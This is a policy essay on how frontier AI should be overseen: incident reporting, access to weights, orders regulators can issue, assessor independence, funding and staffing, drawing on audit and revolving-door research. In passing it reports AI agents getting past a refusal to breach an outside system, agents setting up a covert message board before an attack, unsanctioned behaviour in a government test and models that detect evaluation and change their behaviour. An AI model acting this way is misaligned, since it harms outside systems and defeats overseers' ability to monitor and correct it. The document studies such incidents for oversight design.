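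The email came 83 days after the breach and at least four weeks after OpenAI had written the incident down. Better access to logs might have led to an earlier record, though an outside evaluator would also have struggled with billions of runs. A duty to report would have been enough to shorten the delay after that. Under a 72-hour rule like the FRONTIER Act's, counted from 12 August, the notice would have arrived nearly four weeks sooner, provided the law treated such a minor breach as an incident. The notice would also have needed to go somewhere better than a public inbox, such as a single office with someone on duty.

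### Weights and code

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An evaluator with the weights and code can retrain the model to draw out hidden abilities and study its internal workings without asking the developer to approve each experiment. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem of oversight. Recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

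Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque largely because its workings are a trade secret. If they were disclosed, any competent statistician could assess it. But nobody can yet read a frontier model's intentions from its weights. Rost's broader comparison of six governance arrangements is more tentative, since it depends on one person's ratings and offers its patterns as hypotheses.

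An oversight body can usually run the experiments it needs on the developer's machines, so it gains less from having its own copy of the weights than their place in the table suggests. If it has to bargain over access, it should ask first for internal models and the logs of their use, which would have helped in both OpenAI cases.

### The terms of access

Company discretion, non-disclosure agreements and release-by-release access each affect what an evaluator is willing or able to report.

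When developers can choose whom to admit, an evaluator who reports an unwelcome finding may not be let back in. The July investigators had a broader worry about discouraging future invitations, which was that any developer that later had an incident might decide to keep outsiders away. Even an evaluator with no selfish motive could soften a report for this reason.

When an evaluator has signed a non-disclosure agreement, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing or may not say what it found. The private version of the July report contained more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. But their report did state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. An honest developer loses almost nothing by allowing such a statement, so there is little excuse for an agreement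 that forbids one.

When evaluators get access to one release at a time, they work under a deadline just when the developer most wants good news. They also have difficulty following a fault from one version to the next. And because they will always need another invitation soon, they are under constant pressure to stay on good terms with the developer.

An evaluator with a statutory right of access can publish a damning report without losing that access. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when documents are not enough. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a right to unredacted records. But such rights have gaps. The AI Act mainly concerns models that a company places on the market, so it would probably not have covered the prototype behind the July attack.

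A legal right to a developer's files also doesn't guarantee that its staff will help willingly. In August, during a crisis of their own, OpenAI's staff assembled new datasets that the investigators asked for and let them use up to ten times as much computing power. A company answering a legal demand might have sent only what the wording required. The better arrangement combines a legal minimum of access that no developer can withdraw with additional voluntary access, such as that given to embedded evaluators.

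The case for compulsory access is stronger for serious incidents than for routine tests. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), required by law once an incident passes a set severity. The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States. It can subpoena evidence, and manufacturers give it technical help, but its own staff write the analysis. METR has proposed something milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and to have the worst ones investigated for their root causes, ideally by independent researchers.

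A severity threshold would have to be set carefully. The Medicare breach would hardly qualify based on the harm it did, yet it involved an agent going past a refusal on someone else's system, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Any unauthorised entry into an outside system should probably trigger at least a report, whatever the damage.

### The ladder of orders

Access tells an oversight body what is wrong. To get it put right, the body needs a series of powers that it can use in proportion to the problem:

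1. **Question.** The developer must answer in writing by a set date, with a penalty for a false answer.
2. **Publish.** The body makes a finding public, along with any refusal to answer.
3. **Require correction.** An order names the fault, the deadline and the evidence that will count as a repair.
4. **Delay release.** The model stays off the market until the developer meets a stated condition.
5. **Halt.** The developer stops training a model or using it, including inside the company.

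The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a new label for a medical device, order a recall or withdraw permission to sell it. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong partly because of these powers. The FDA can respond to a badly worded warning without removing a useful device from hospitals.

A body that can only halt has no such choice. Suppose a fault in a model has a probability p of causing a loss L. An order costs C and removes a fraction r of the expected loss. The order is worth making when

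p > C / (r·L)

Suppose a fault could cause a disaster costing $10 billion. A halt that costs $500 million and removes all the risk is justified only if the chance of disaster is above 5%. A correction that costs $10 million and removes half the risk is justified above 0.2%. If the chance is 2%, a regulator that can only order a halt will do nothing, even though the correction would be well worth its cost. Between 5% and about 10%, a halt is better than nothing, but the correction is better still. These figures are invented, but whenever a halt costs much more than a correction, some risks will be too small to justify the halt and large enough to justify the correction.

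In practice, regulators would be more reluctant to order a halt than this calculation suggests. A halt immediately hurts an identifiable company and its share price, while nobody sees a disaster that the halt prevented. A regulator expecting a lawsuit will also wait for stronger evidence. Developers know this, so the threat of a halt does little to make them fix moderate faults. The corrective orders promised in the November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would let regulators require those fixes without ordering a halt.

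A power can be useful even if it is rarely used. In 2011 Congress gave the FDA authority to order recalls of contaminated food, and the agency first used it in 2018. Until then, companies had usually withdrawn products themselves once the agency pressed them. The threat of an order worked because the FDA could inspect, warn and publicise before it had to order a recall.

A halt also needs a rule for ending it. On 5 July, three days before the agents behind the Hugging Face attack set up their message board, OpenAI began a security investigation because agents had overloaded an internal software repository. It paused some evaluations, repaired the weakness it found and replaced the repository with a fresh copy. On 7 July it approved a restart, and the attack grew out of the experiments that followed. An outside body with the power to require correction could have asked for evidence that agents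 could not communicate through the new copy before anyone launched tens of thousands of them. That body might also have missed the problem, but OpenAI would have had to satisfy someone with no stake in the schedule.

Delaying a release would not have helped in that case, because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. Overseers' orders have to cover training and internal use if they are to apply to the models that caused the worst incidents of 2026.

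### Secrets and tiered disclosure

Nguyen and colleagues raise the risk of espionage against any body with access to every frontier developer. That risk is greatest if the body keeps its own copies of weights, since a single break-in could expose several companies. It is smaller if examiners work on the developers' premises and take away only their findings. The July investigators worked in roughly this way, and OpenAI sent them their draft and some supporting material after the first visit.

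Findings can be dangerous too, which is the reason for tiered disclosure. Suppose a test shows that a model can plan an attack on a city's water supply. Under the three tiers Nguyen and colleagues propose, the public would see a poor rating for cyber risk. The developer would receive, in confidence, what it needs to reproduce and repair the fault. Only people with security clearance would see the details of the capability. Directors and legislators who have to decide about the model can usually do without the plan, but besides the rating they need to know how serious the danger is, how sure the testers are and what the developer has done about it.

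The same proposal includes a small cleared group within the intelligence community that would use what the government knows about real threats to improve the tests, but would not write them. Nguyen and colleagues want to avoid creating an oversight body that turns into a branch of the intelligence services without their usual protections. They also want to avoid a body so wary of secrets that it leaves dangerous capabilities unexamined, so that the United States first learns of them from an adversary. If the body also oversees models that the government runs, it will need its own cleared unit, because otherwise intelligence staff would help judge their own agencies' systems.

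Tiers can also be used to hide embarrassing findings. Australians learned the timeline of the Medicare breach because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the papers and a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. A developer or agency embarrassed by a finding should not decide how secret it is. The cleared unit could decide instead, publish a list describing in general terms what it has withheld, and set a date for reviewing each item.

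An oversight body that runs models without safeguards can also cause a security incident itself, as UK AISI did. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no live monitoring of the exercise, and it admits that it did not revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for such access, is introducing live monitoring and is auditing past tests for similar behaviour. It also intends to have METR review the incident independently, though the two organisations were still working out the scope when AISI published its account.

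## Funding, appointment and removal

An assessor who can see everything may still soften a report if the developer can decline to renew the contract. A public official faces similar pressure if a minister can dismiss her or cut her budget. Whoever sets up an oversight body must therefore decide who pays, who picks the assessors, who appoints and dismisses the head, how long terms run and who may publish. AI assessors have not worked long enough under different arrangements for anyone to compare the results, so most of the evidence below comes from finance and environmental regulation.

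### Who pays

The quickest arrangement is for the developer to pay its own assessor. It costs taxpayers nothing, and a good fee attracts scarce experts. The usual warning against it is the example of credit ratings, where the company or bank issuing a bond normally pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and write that it undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

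*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies suggesting that rating agencies' financial interests affected their credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency already employed people who could assess the securities more accurately, so hiring more experts would probably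 not have fixed its ratings.

A compulsory levy on the industry raises money that no single company can withhold, and the income grows with the industry. But if only a few frontier developers paid the levy, the oversight body's budget would depend on their fortunes, and they would want a say in how it was spent. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, relies on industry fees for much of its work on new drugs, and it negotiates performance goals with drug companies before Congress renews the fees every five years. Setting the levy by a formula written into law would give the companies fewer chances to bargain.

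An endowment goes further, because the donor gives up the capital for good. Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, recommends an irrevocable endowment for a small AI governance research institute that would cost about $12 million a year. If the institute spent 4% of its capital annually, it would need $300 million. At that rate, the $100 million a year that the June draft of the Great American AI Act offered CAISI would require an endowment of $2.5 billion. Endowments therefore suit research bodies better than large testing offices, whose costs may also rise with each generation of models.

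A host institution can close a body even when its funding is secure. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, but according to Wallsten, neither the quality of its work nor its funding was the reason. He thinks the institute, with its outside donors and high public profile, did not fit rules written for managing faculty and degree programmes. He wants his own institute to be freestanding, with a way to close it if it stops being useful. Without such a provision, an endowed body that does poor work could continue indefinitely.

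Multi-year budgets are a more modest option. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, started with £5 million over five years. Such a commitment lets staff begin long projects and publish an unpopular report without losing the next year's funding, but that risk returns as renewal approaches.

| Source of money | What speaks for it | Who can still cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | It is quick and can match private salaries | The developer, by not renewing |
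| Annual public budget | Elected representatives control the spending | The government or legislature, every year |
| Multi-year budget | The body can plan ahead and survive one unpopular report | The funder at renewal, or a legislature that changes the law |
| Compulsory levy | No single company can withhold its share | The legislature that imposed it |
| Endowment | The donor cannot take the capital back | Almost nobody, even if the work is poor |

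Public funding keeps an oversight body from depending on developers for money, but ministers can redirect or defund it. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of just $10 million, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned it into CAISI less than two years after its creation. Wallsten writes that Lutnick called the institute's earlier mission "censorship", and that the change completely shifted the mission from safety to deregulation.

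That description now looks too strong. By July 2026 CAISI was examining unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and studying whether models could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The administration had started with limited oversight and then become more active. The testing survived only because the administration found it useful. A levy or a five-year budget would not have prevented the change in 2025, since the secretary could have redirected that money too. Congress would have had to write the institute's purpose into law to prevent it.

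### Who picks the assessor

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it is a working example of a levy. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

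After the reform, the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform enacted in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

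Proposals for AI borrow from these rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, limits on other paid work, and disclosure of financial ties. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in frontier companies, so strictly barring them could leave too few qualified auditors, while admitting them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts.

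Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord does not define who qualifies as an outside auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real.

Even strict conflict rules leave the auditor with a client who can drop it. Suppose an assessor earns a yearly fee F and expects to lose the contract with probability d after an unfavourable report. Softening the report saves d·F on average. If someone discovers the softening, which happens with probability q, the assessor loses L in fines and lost business. Honesty pays only if

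q > d·F / L

Suppose an assessor earns a $5 million fee, has a 40% chance of being dismissed after a bad report, and would lose $20 million if caught hiding bad findings. Reporting those findings honestly then costs the assessor $2 million on average, so honesty pays only if the chance of detection exceeds 10%. If the assessor expected to keep the client for five years, $25 million in fees would be at stake, and the threshold would rise to 50%. A long relationship gives an assessor time to understand a developer's systems, but it also increases the income the assessor could lose by reporting honestly.

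If a public body assigns the assessor and the developer cannot dismiss it, d falls to nearly zero, and even a small chance of detection is enough to keep the assessor honest. This calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many people honest whatever the chance of detection. It also leaves out bribes and hopes of a later job, which public assignment does not remove, and the value of continued access, which matters even to an assessor that takes no fee.

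### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested assigning auditors to plants in a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

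The court's safeguards barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and let the regulator withdraw a cheating auditor's certificate. But plants hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. According to auditors and plants, a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it would have cost an auditor to take the readings.

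The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233 under new ones:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.
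3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old rules. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure was unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

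The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

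The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. This is probably because truthful reports changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

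Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They could not say which of the four changes had the most effect, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because higher pay without back-checks would have let auditors take the money without reporting accurately, and with back-checks alone auditors could still have won clients by being known as lenient. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might in time start colluding with auditors.

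### Back-checks on AI assessors

Paying assessors for accuracy is poorly suited to AI. A second team can check a factory's waste water readings within days by measuring again, but nobody can check an estimate of the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe in that way. If a model causes no disaster for five years, a careless assessor who approved it looks as competent as a careful one. Pay for accuracy would mostly reward assessors for agreeing with the second team, and both could be making the same mistake.

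Much of an assessor's work concerns facts that someone else can check. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model, draw a new sample from the logs, or find out whether the developer ran the evaluations it claimed. Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, the two teams would have to compare rates over many runs rather than single results. The check of 100 message-board posts that exposed the gaps in OpenAI's first set of transcripts was a similar second check of a developer's data. Such checks need records made at the time of the events. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late.

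In the invented example, a back-checker who repeats 20% of an assessor's work, as in Gujarat, and recognises a softened finding half the time has a 10% chance of detecting it. At that rate, the assessor's expected loss from softening exactly equals the gain. If the finding is a judgement, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, the back-checker might be able to prove softening only one time in ten. The chance of detection then falls to 2%, and the loss would have to exceed $100 million to deter softening, which a nonprofit evaluator with a few dozen staff could not pay. For judgements, taking away the developer's power to dismiss the assessor is therefore more practical than raising the penalty. This supports having the government assign the verifiers, as the November revisions to the FRONTIER Act propose.

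Random assignment of assessors would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year, because only a few organisations can test frontier models well and some of those specialise in one kind of risk. A new assessor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. For settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. A public body could choose from a shortlist, appoint an assessor for perhaps three years, and let the developer object only over a specific conflict of interest. With so few frontier developers, it could also back-check some of the work at each one.

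### Who appoints and dismisses the head

Letting a president or minister choose the head alone is fast, and voters know whom to blame for a bad choice. The drawback is that the post can change hands quickly, as it did at CAISI in 2026. Collin Burns lost the job of director after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure.

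A candidate's past job at a developer is a reasonable concern. A published rule on former employment would let the government decide before an appointment whether that job is disqualifying, and would make it harder to use the job later as a pretext for removing someone whose findings were unwelcome.

Trahan has proposed Senate confirmation for the head of the FRONTIER Act's scheme, which would give a second institution a say in who gets the job. A board can involve more institutions in the choice. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats in a new standards body for allied governments and public interest organisations, partly because allies will be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that the industry funds. However, a board acts more slowly than a single director, and its members may defend the interests of whoever appointed them.

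Dismissal has become the harder problem in the United States. Federal law gave members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, seven-year terms and let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, saying their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had acted lawfully and that the limits on removal were unconstitutional.

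According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the court left room for protection from removal only where an agency "exercises no part of the executive power". Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies* explains that the ruling could reach dozens of agencies, although the court signalled that the Federal Reserve may be different. The majority's reasoning has some force, since officials who use executive power should answer to someone voters can remove. The dissenters warned that the ruling would weaken a safeguard against political influence over regulators.

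Under the ruling, Congress can give a federal AI body strong powers or a head protected from removal, but probably not both. An agency that can halt a model almost certainly exercises executive power, so the president could dismiss its head at will. The head of a body that only investigates and reports to Congress has a better chance of staying protected. For example, only Congress can remove the head of the Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term.

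One sensible response is to have an agency under the president issue the orders, and a separate office that answers to Congress keep its own copy of the evidence and check some of the assessors' work. The president could still replace a regulator who wanted to stop a favoured model, but could not suppress the findings as easily.

Other countries have more choice. Britain's Parliament, for example, could make UK AISI a separate body and allow ministers to dismiss its head only for stated reasons.

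### How long terms run

A head whose term outlasts one government has to work with leaders who did not choose her. Staggered terms on a board normally prevent one president from filling every seat at once. A single non-renewable term also removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. But a long term can keep a poor choice in office for years, and AI changes fast enough that a head's technical knowledge may become outdated.

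After *Slaughter*, a fixed term no longer stops a president from dismissing the head of an American regulator early. It still makes the dismissal conspicuous, because the president has to remove the head rather than decline to renew her term. The head's term and the budget should end in different years. Otherwise a government could replace the head and cut the budget at the same time, when nobody at the oversight body would be established enough to object.

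Limiting how long an assessor may serve one client does not remove the assessor's incentive to be lenient. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were falsifying more than a quarter of their readings. Auditors who had to leave one plant still wanted the next plant to hire them, and leniency helped them get hired. Rotation helps much more when someone other than the client chooses the successor.

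### Who may publish

If the developer must consent to publication, it can speak freely to the assessor and keep its trade secrets, but it can also suppress a bad result. Ministers could also suppress a finding that embarrasses them by classifying it. The strongest arrangement gives the oversight body the right to publish on a fixed date, after the developer and the security services have had a set time to ask for redactions.

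Sending a report to the regulator is not a full substitute for publishing it. Gujarat's regulator received every audit that plants submitted, but it thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. If a report is published, people with other information can at least scrutinize it. To make that possible, Desai wants each report to explain its scope, limitations and material findings.

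Publication would also let outsiders look for bias across many reports. Strobl and Xia were able to compare issuer-paid ratings with investor-paid ones because two agencies had rated the same companies. Researchers could do the same for AI if two assessors with different funders sometimes examined the same model and published their conclusions separately. If assessors paid by developers tended to reach milder conclusions, that would be a good reason to change who pays them, although it would not show which assessor was right about a catastrophic risk.

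The law should also require the body to publish completed findings on schedule, whoever leads it. A minister would then gain much less by dismissing the head the week before a damaging report is due.

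## Hiring and keeping people who understand the systems

Secure funding is of little use to an oversight body that cannot hire people able to test a frontier model. Those people can earn several times as much at the companies they would examine, and CAISI has already lost some of its best.

### Pay and headcount

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. That same month, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed an opening for an AI research scientist at CAISI with a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. OpenAI's average award was nearly eight times the top of that range, even before salary. The average overstates what a typical tester would get, because a few star researchers receive very large awards. But Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for research engineers commonly offered more than $300,000 in salary alone.

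UK AISI pays its technical staff about as much as CAISI does. Its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* offered £65,000 to £145,000 in September 2026 for researchers who attack models' safeguards. The EU AI Office has paid less, with earlier postings ranging from $55,000 to $120,000, although EU staff pay very little tax, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

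The teams are small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff in July. The EU AI Office has about 145 people, but only 71 work in the two units that enforce the AI Act, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Fewer still work on the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number at 36, while the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the safety unit had over 40 in a reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, estimates that the work needs more than 150 people and attributes the slow hiring largely to the EU's fixed pay scales.

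CAISI's recent losses are harder to blame on pay. In July it still had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. People like him had already accepted a large pay cut. But in June the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and its tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Christiano and two directors left within the year. In October the administration was planning to move three more senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. It has also renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the office still had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

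A researcher who gives up most of her income to influence policy has little reason to stay if nobody is allowed to read her work or required to respond to it. UK AISI advertises opportunities to publish and direct lines to the prime minister's office, and matching that would cost CAISI almost nothing.

Insecure contracts also make recruitment harder. New contract staff at the EU AI Office start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. In a recent NIST posting for CAISI, the appointment could be extended to four years, but the new hire might have to serve a one-year trial. The job ends after that trial unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the employee advances the public interest. This gives the agency's head an easy way to drop an evaluator who has reported something unwelcome.

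### The skills

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is a call for about 40 people to join the enforcement team during 2027, and it is probably the most complete public description of the staff an AI regulator needs. Together with the British and American advertisements and the incidents of 2026, it suggests five kinds of work:

- Evaluators design tests and run them, and also have to work out what a result means. The think tank IFP points out that they must read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.
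- Security specialists try to break a model's safeguards and check how well the developer protects its weights from theft.
- Incident investigators reconstruct what happened from logs and interviews. Hardly anyone has done this for AI agents, so most recruits would have to come from computer forensics or accident investigation.
- Lawyers turn a finding into an order that survives a challenge. The Commission wants people who have already worked on audits or investigations, for instance in competition or product safety law.
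- Operations staff sort incoming messages, track deadlines and notice when a developer's answers are inconsistent. In Australia they might have passed on OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sooner.

The last two groups are easier to hire because governments already employ many such people and frontier developers do not set their market salaries. The shortage is mainly in the first three. NIST hires for CAISI under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", which lets it skip the usual ranking of applicants.

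### Five ways to recruit

The most direct remedy is to exempt technical staff from civil service pay limits, as Britain has done for UK AISI. At the top level of its red team, staff receive a base salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395, which nearly doubles their pay. American law also allows some salaries above the normal ceiling, and IFP recommends using these exceptions for senior researchers. IFP estimates that a technical employee with a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000 in total. At that rate, CAISI's regular budget of $10 million would cover 28 people if none of it went to computing. Giving each of them another $150,000 would cost $4.2 million, which is 42% of that budget but a very small amount for the federal government.

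Paying higher salaries with public money creates no new tie to a developer, so this remedy brings the smallest conflict of interest. It also appears to work. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. But part of that difference must be due to UK AISI's larger budget and staff.

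Secondments are quicker and cheaper. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that he wanted talented people to do "tours of duty" at CAISI, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. UK AISI's parent department already encourages people in industry to spend a year in the public sector, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposes a reserve of technologists who could help the government without interrupting their private careers.

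An engineer on loan from OpenAI who tests an OpenAI model is judging the company she will return to. If she tests an Anthropic model, she learns a competitor's secrets. The main American scheme for temporary assignments avoids the most serious of these conflicts because it admits people from universities, nonprofits and other governments but not from companies. Staff from a nonprofit such as METR might still hesitate to offend a developer that their employer relies on for access. Staff on loan from developers are best used to build tools and train permanent staff, without taking part in reviews.

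Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in exchange for public service. The United States has run such a programme for cybersecurity students, CyberCorps, since 2000. The government pays for their studies, and they then work in government for about as long as they were funded. Graduates owe nothing to a developer, but they take several years to train and start as beginners. The government must also have jobs for them. During the federal hiring freeze of 2025, some CyberCorps graduates could not find the posts they were obliged to take and faced having to repay the money.

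Shared testing tools reduce the number of engineers each oversight body needs. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to fund these tools and lend staff to build them, perhaps through MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Shared tools would also make results from different evaluators easier to compare. But developers would have a conflict of interest, because a developer that helps build a test knows how to pass it and may steer the work away from faults that would be expensive to fix. Governments can avoid some of this by building the basic software themselves, as UK AISI did with Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. The specific tests should be kept secret from the companies whose models will be tested.

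IFP is optimistic in expecting the savings to last. It thinks a set of tests can run for many years before needing major updates, but Nguyen and colleagues list among the field's main problems that models soon outgrow benchmarks, so the engineers who build the tests will have to keep replacing them.

The slowest remedy, and probably the most important, is a career in evaluation that lets people advance without leaving. UK AISI already has five technical pay levels and recruits from junior to principal scientist. The EU's six-year limit works against such a career. If a new evaluator takes six months to become useful, she spends a quarter of a two-year stay learning the job, but about 8% of a six-year stay. However, permanent posts make it hard to move an evaluator whose knowledge has gone out of date, and senior members of an established profession may come to defend the methods they know.

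### Future employers

The common worry about the revolving door between regulators and industry is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Nobody has measured this for AI, and studies from other fields have conflicting results.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied examiners at the US patent office, many of whom later join law firms that file applications for clients. Within a technical group, the office assigns applications largely without regard to who filed them, so different examiners' decisions can be compared fairly. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners approved applications from their future employers roughly 8 to 12 percentage points more often, when the overall approval rate was about two-thirds.

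The extra patents drew fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were worse. This weakens the innocent explanation that examiners join firms whose work they already know to be good. Examiners were also more lenient to other plausible employers, which the study identified largely by location, and this leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) reached a different conclusion about bank regulators in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*. They traced careers through a large sample of public CVs and compared them with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for industry when enforcement was intense, though the increase in departures was much smaller than the increase in arrivals. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, one would expect more to leave when enforcement was weak. Lucca,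 Seru and Trebbi suggest that strict regulation makes knowledge of the rules more valuable, so banks pay for people who have it.

Under this "schooling" account, officials have a reason to be strict and to prefer complicated rules, which are worth more to someone who understands them. The evidence for it is less direct than the patent evidence, because state totals cannot show how an examiner treated the bank that later hired him. Trouble in a state's banks could also increase enforcement and the demand for former regulators.

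The two studies can both be right, because the jobs differ. A patent examiner makes many discretionary decisions, each worth money to an identifiable firm, and few people review them afterwards. An AI evaluator who judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is in a similar position, with even fewer possible employers. A red-teamer, by contrast, advances her career by finding flaws that others missed, and a developer looking to hire her would want proof that she can. The risk of leniency is therefore greatest among the people who write the final judgement, and the strictest rules should apply to them.

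### Shares, recusal and cooling-off

The three main public bodies rely on general rules for government staff, none of them written with frontier developers in mind.

| Body | Shares and recusal | Later employment |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Staff disclose their finances confidentially every year. Criminal law bars them from matters that would affect their own holdings, unless an exemption or waiver applies. | They may join a developer at once, but may never represent it to the government on a specific matter they worked on. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. |
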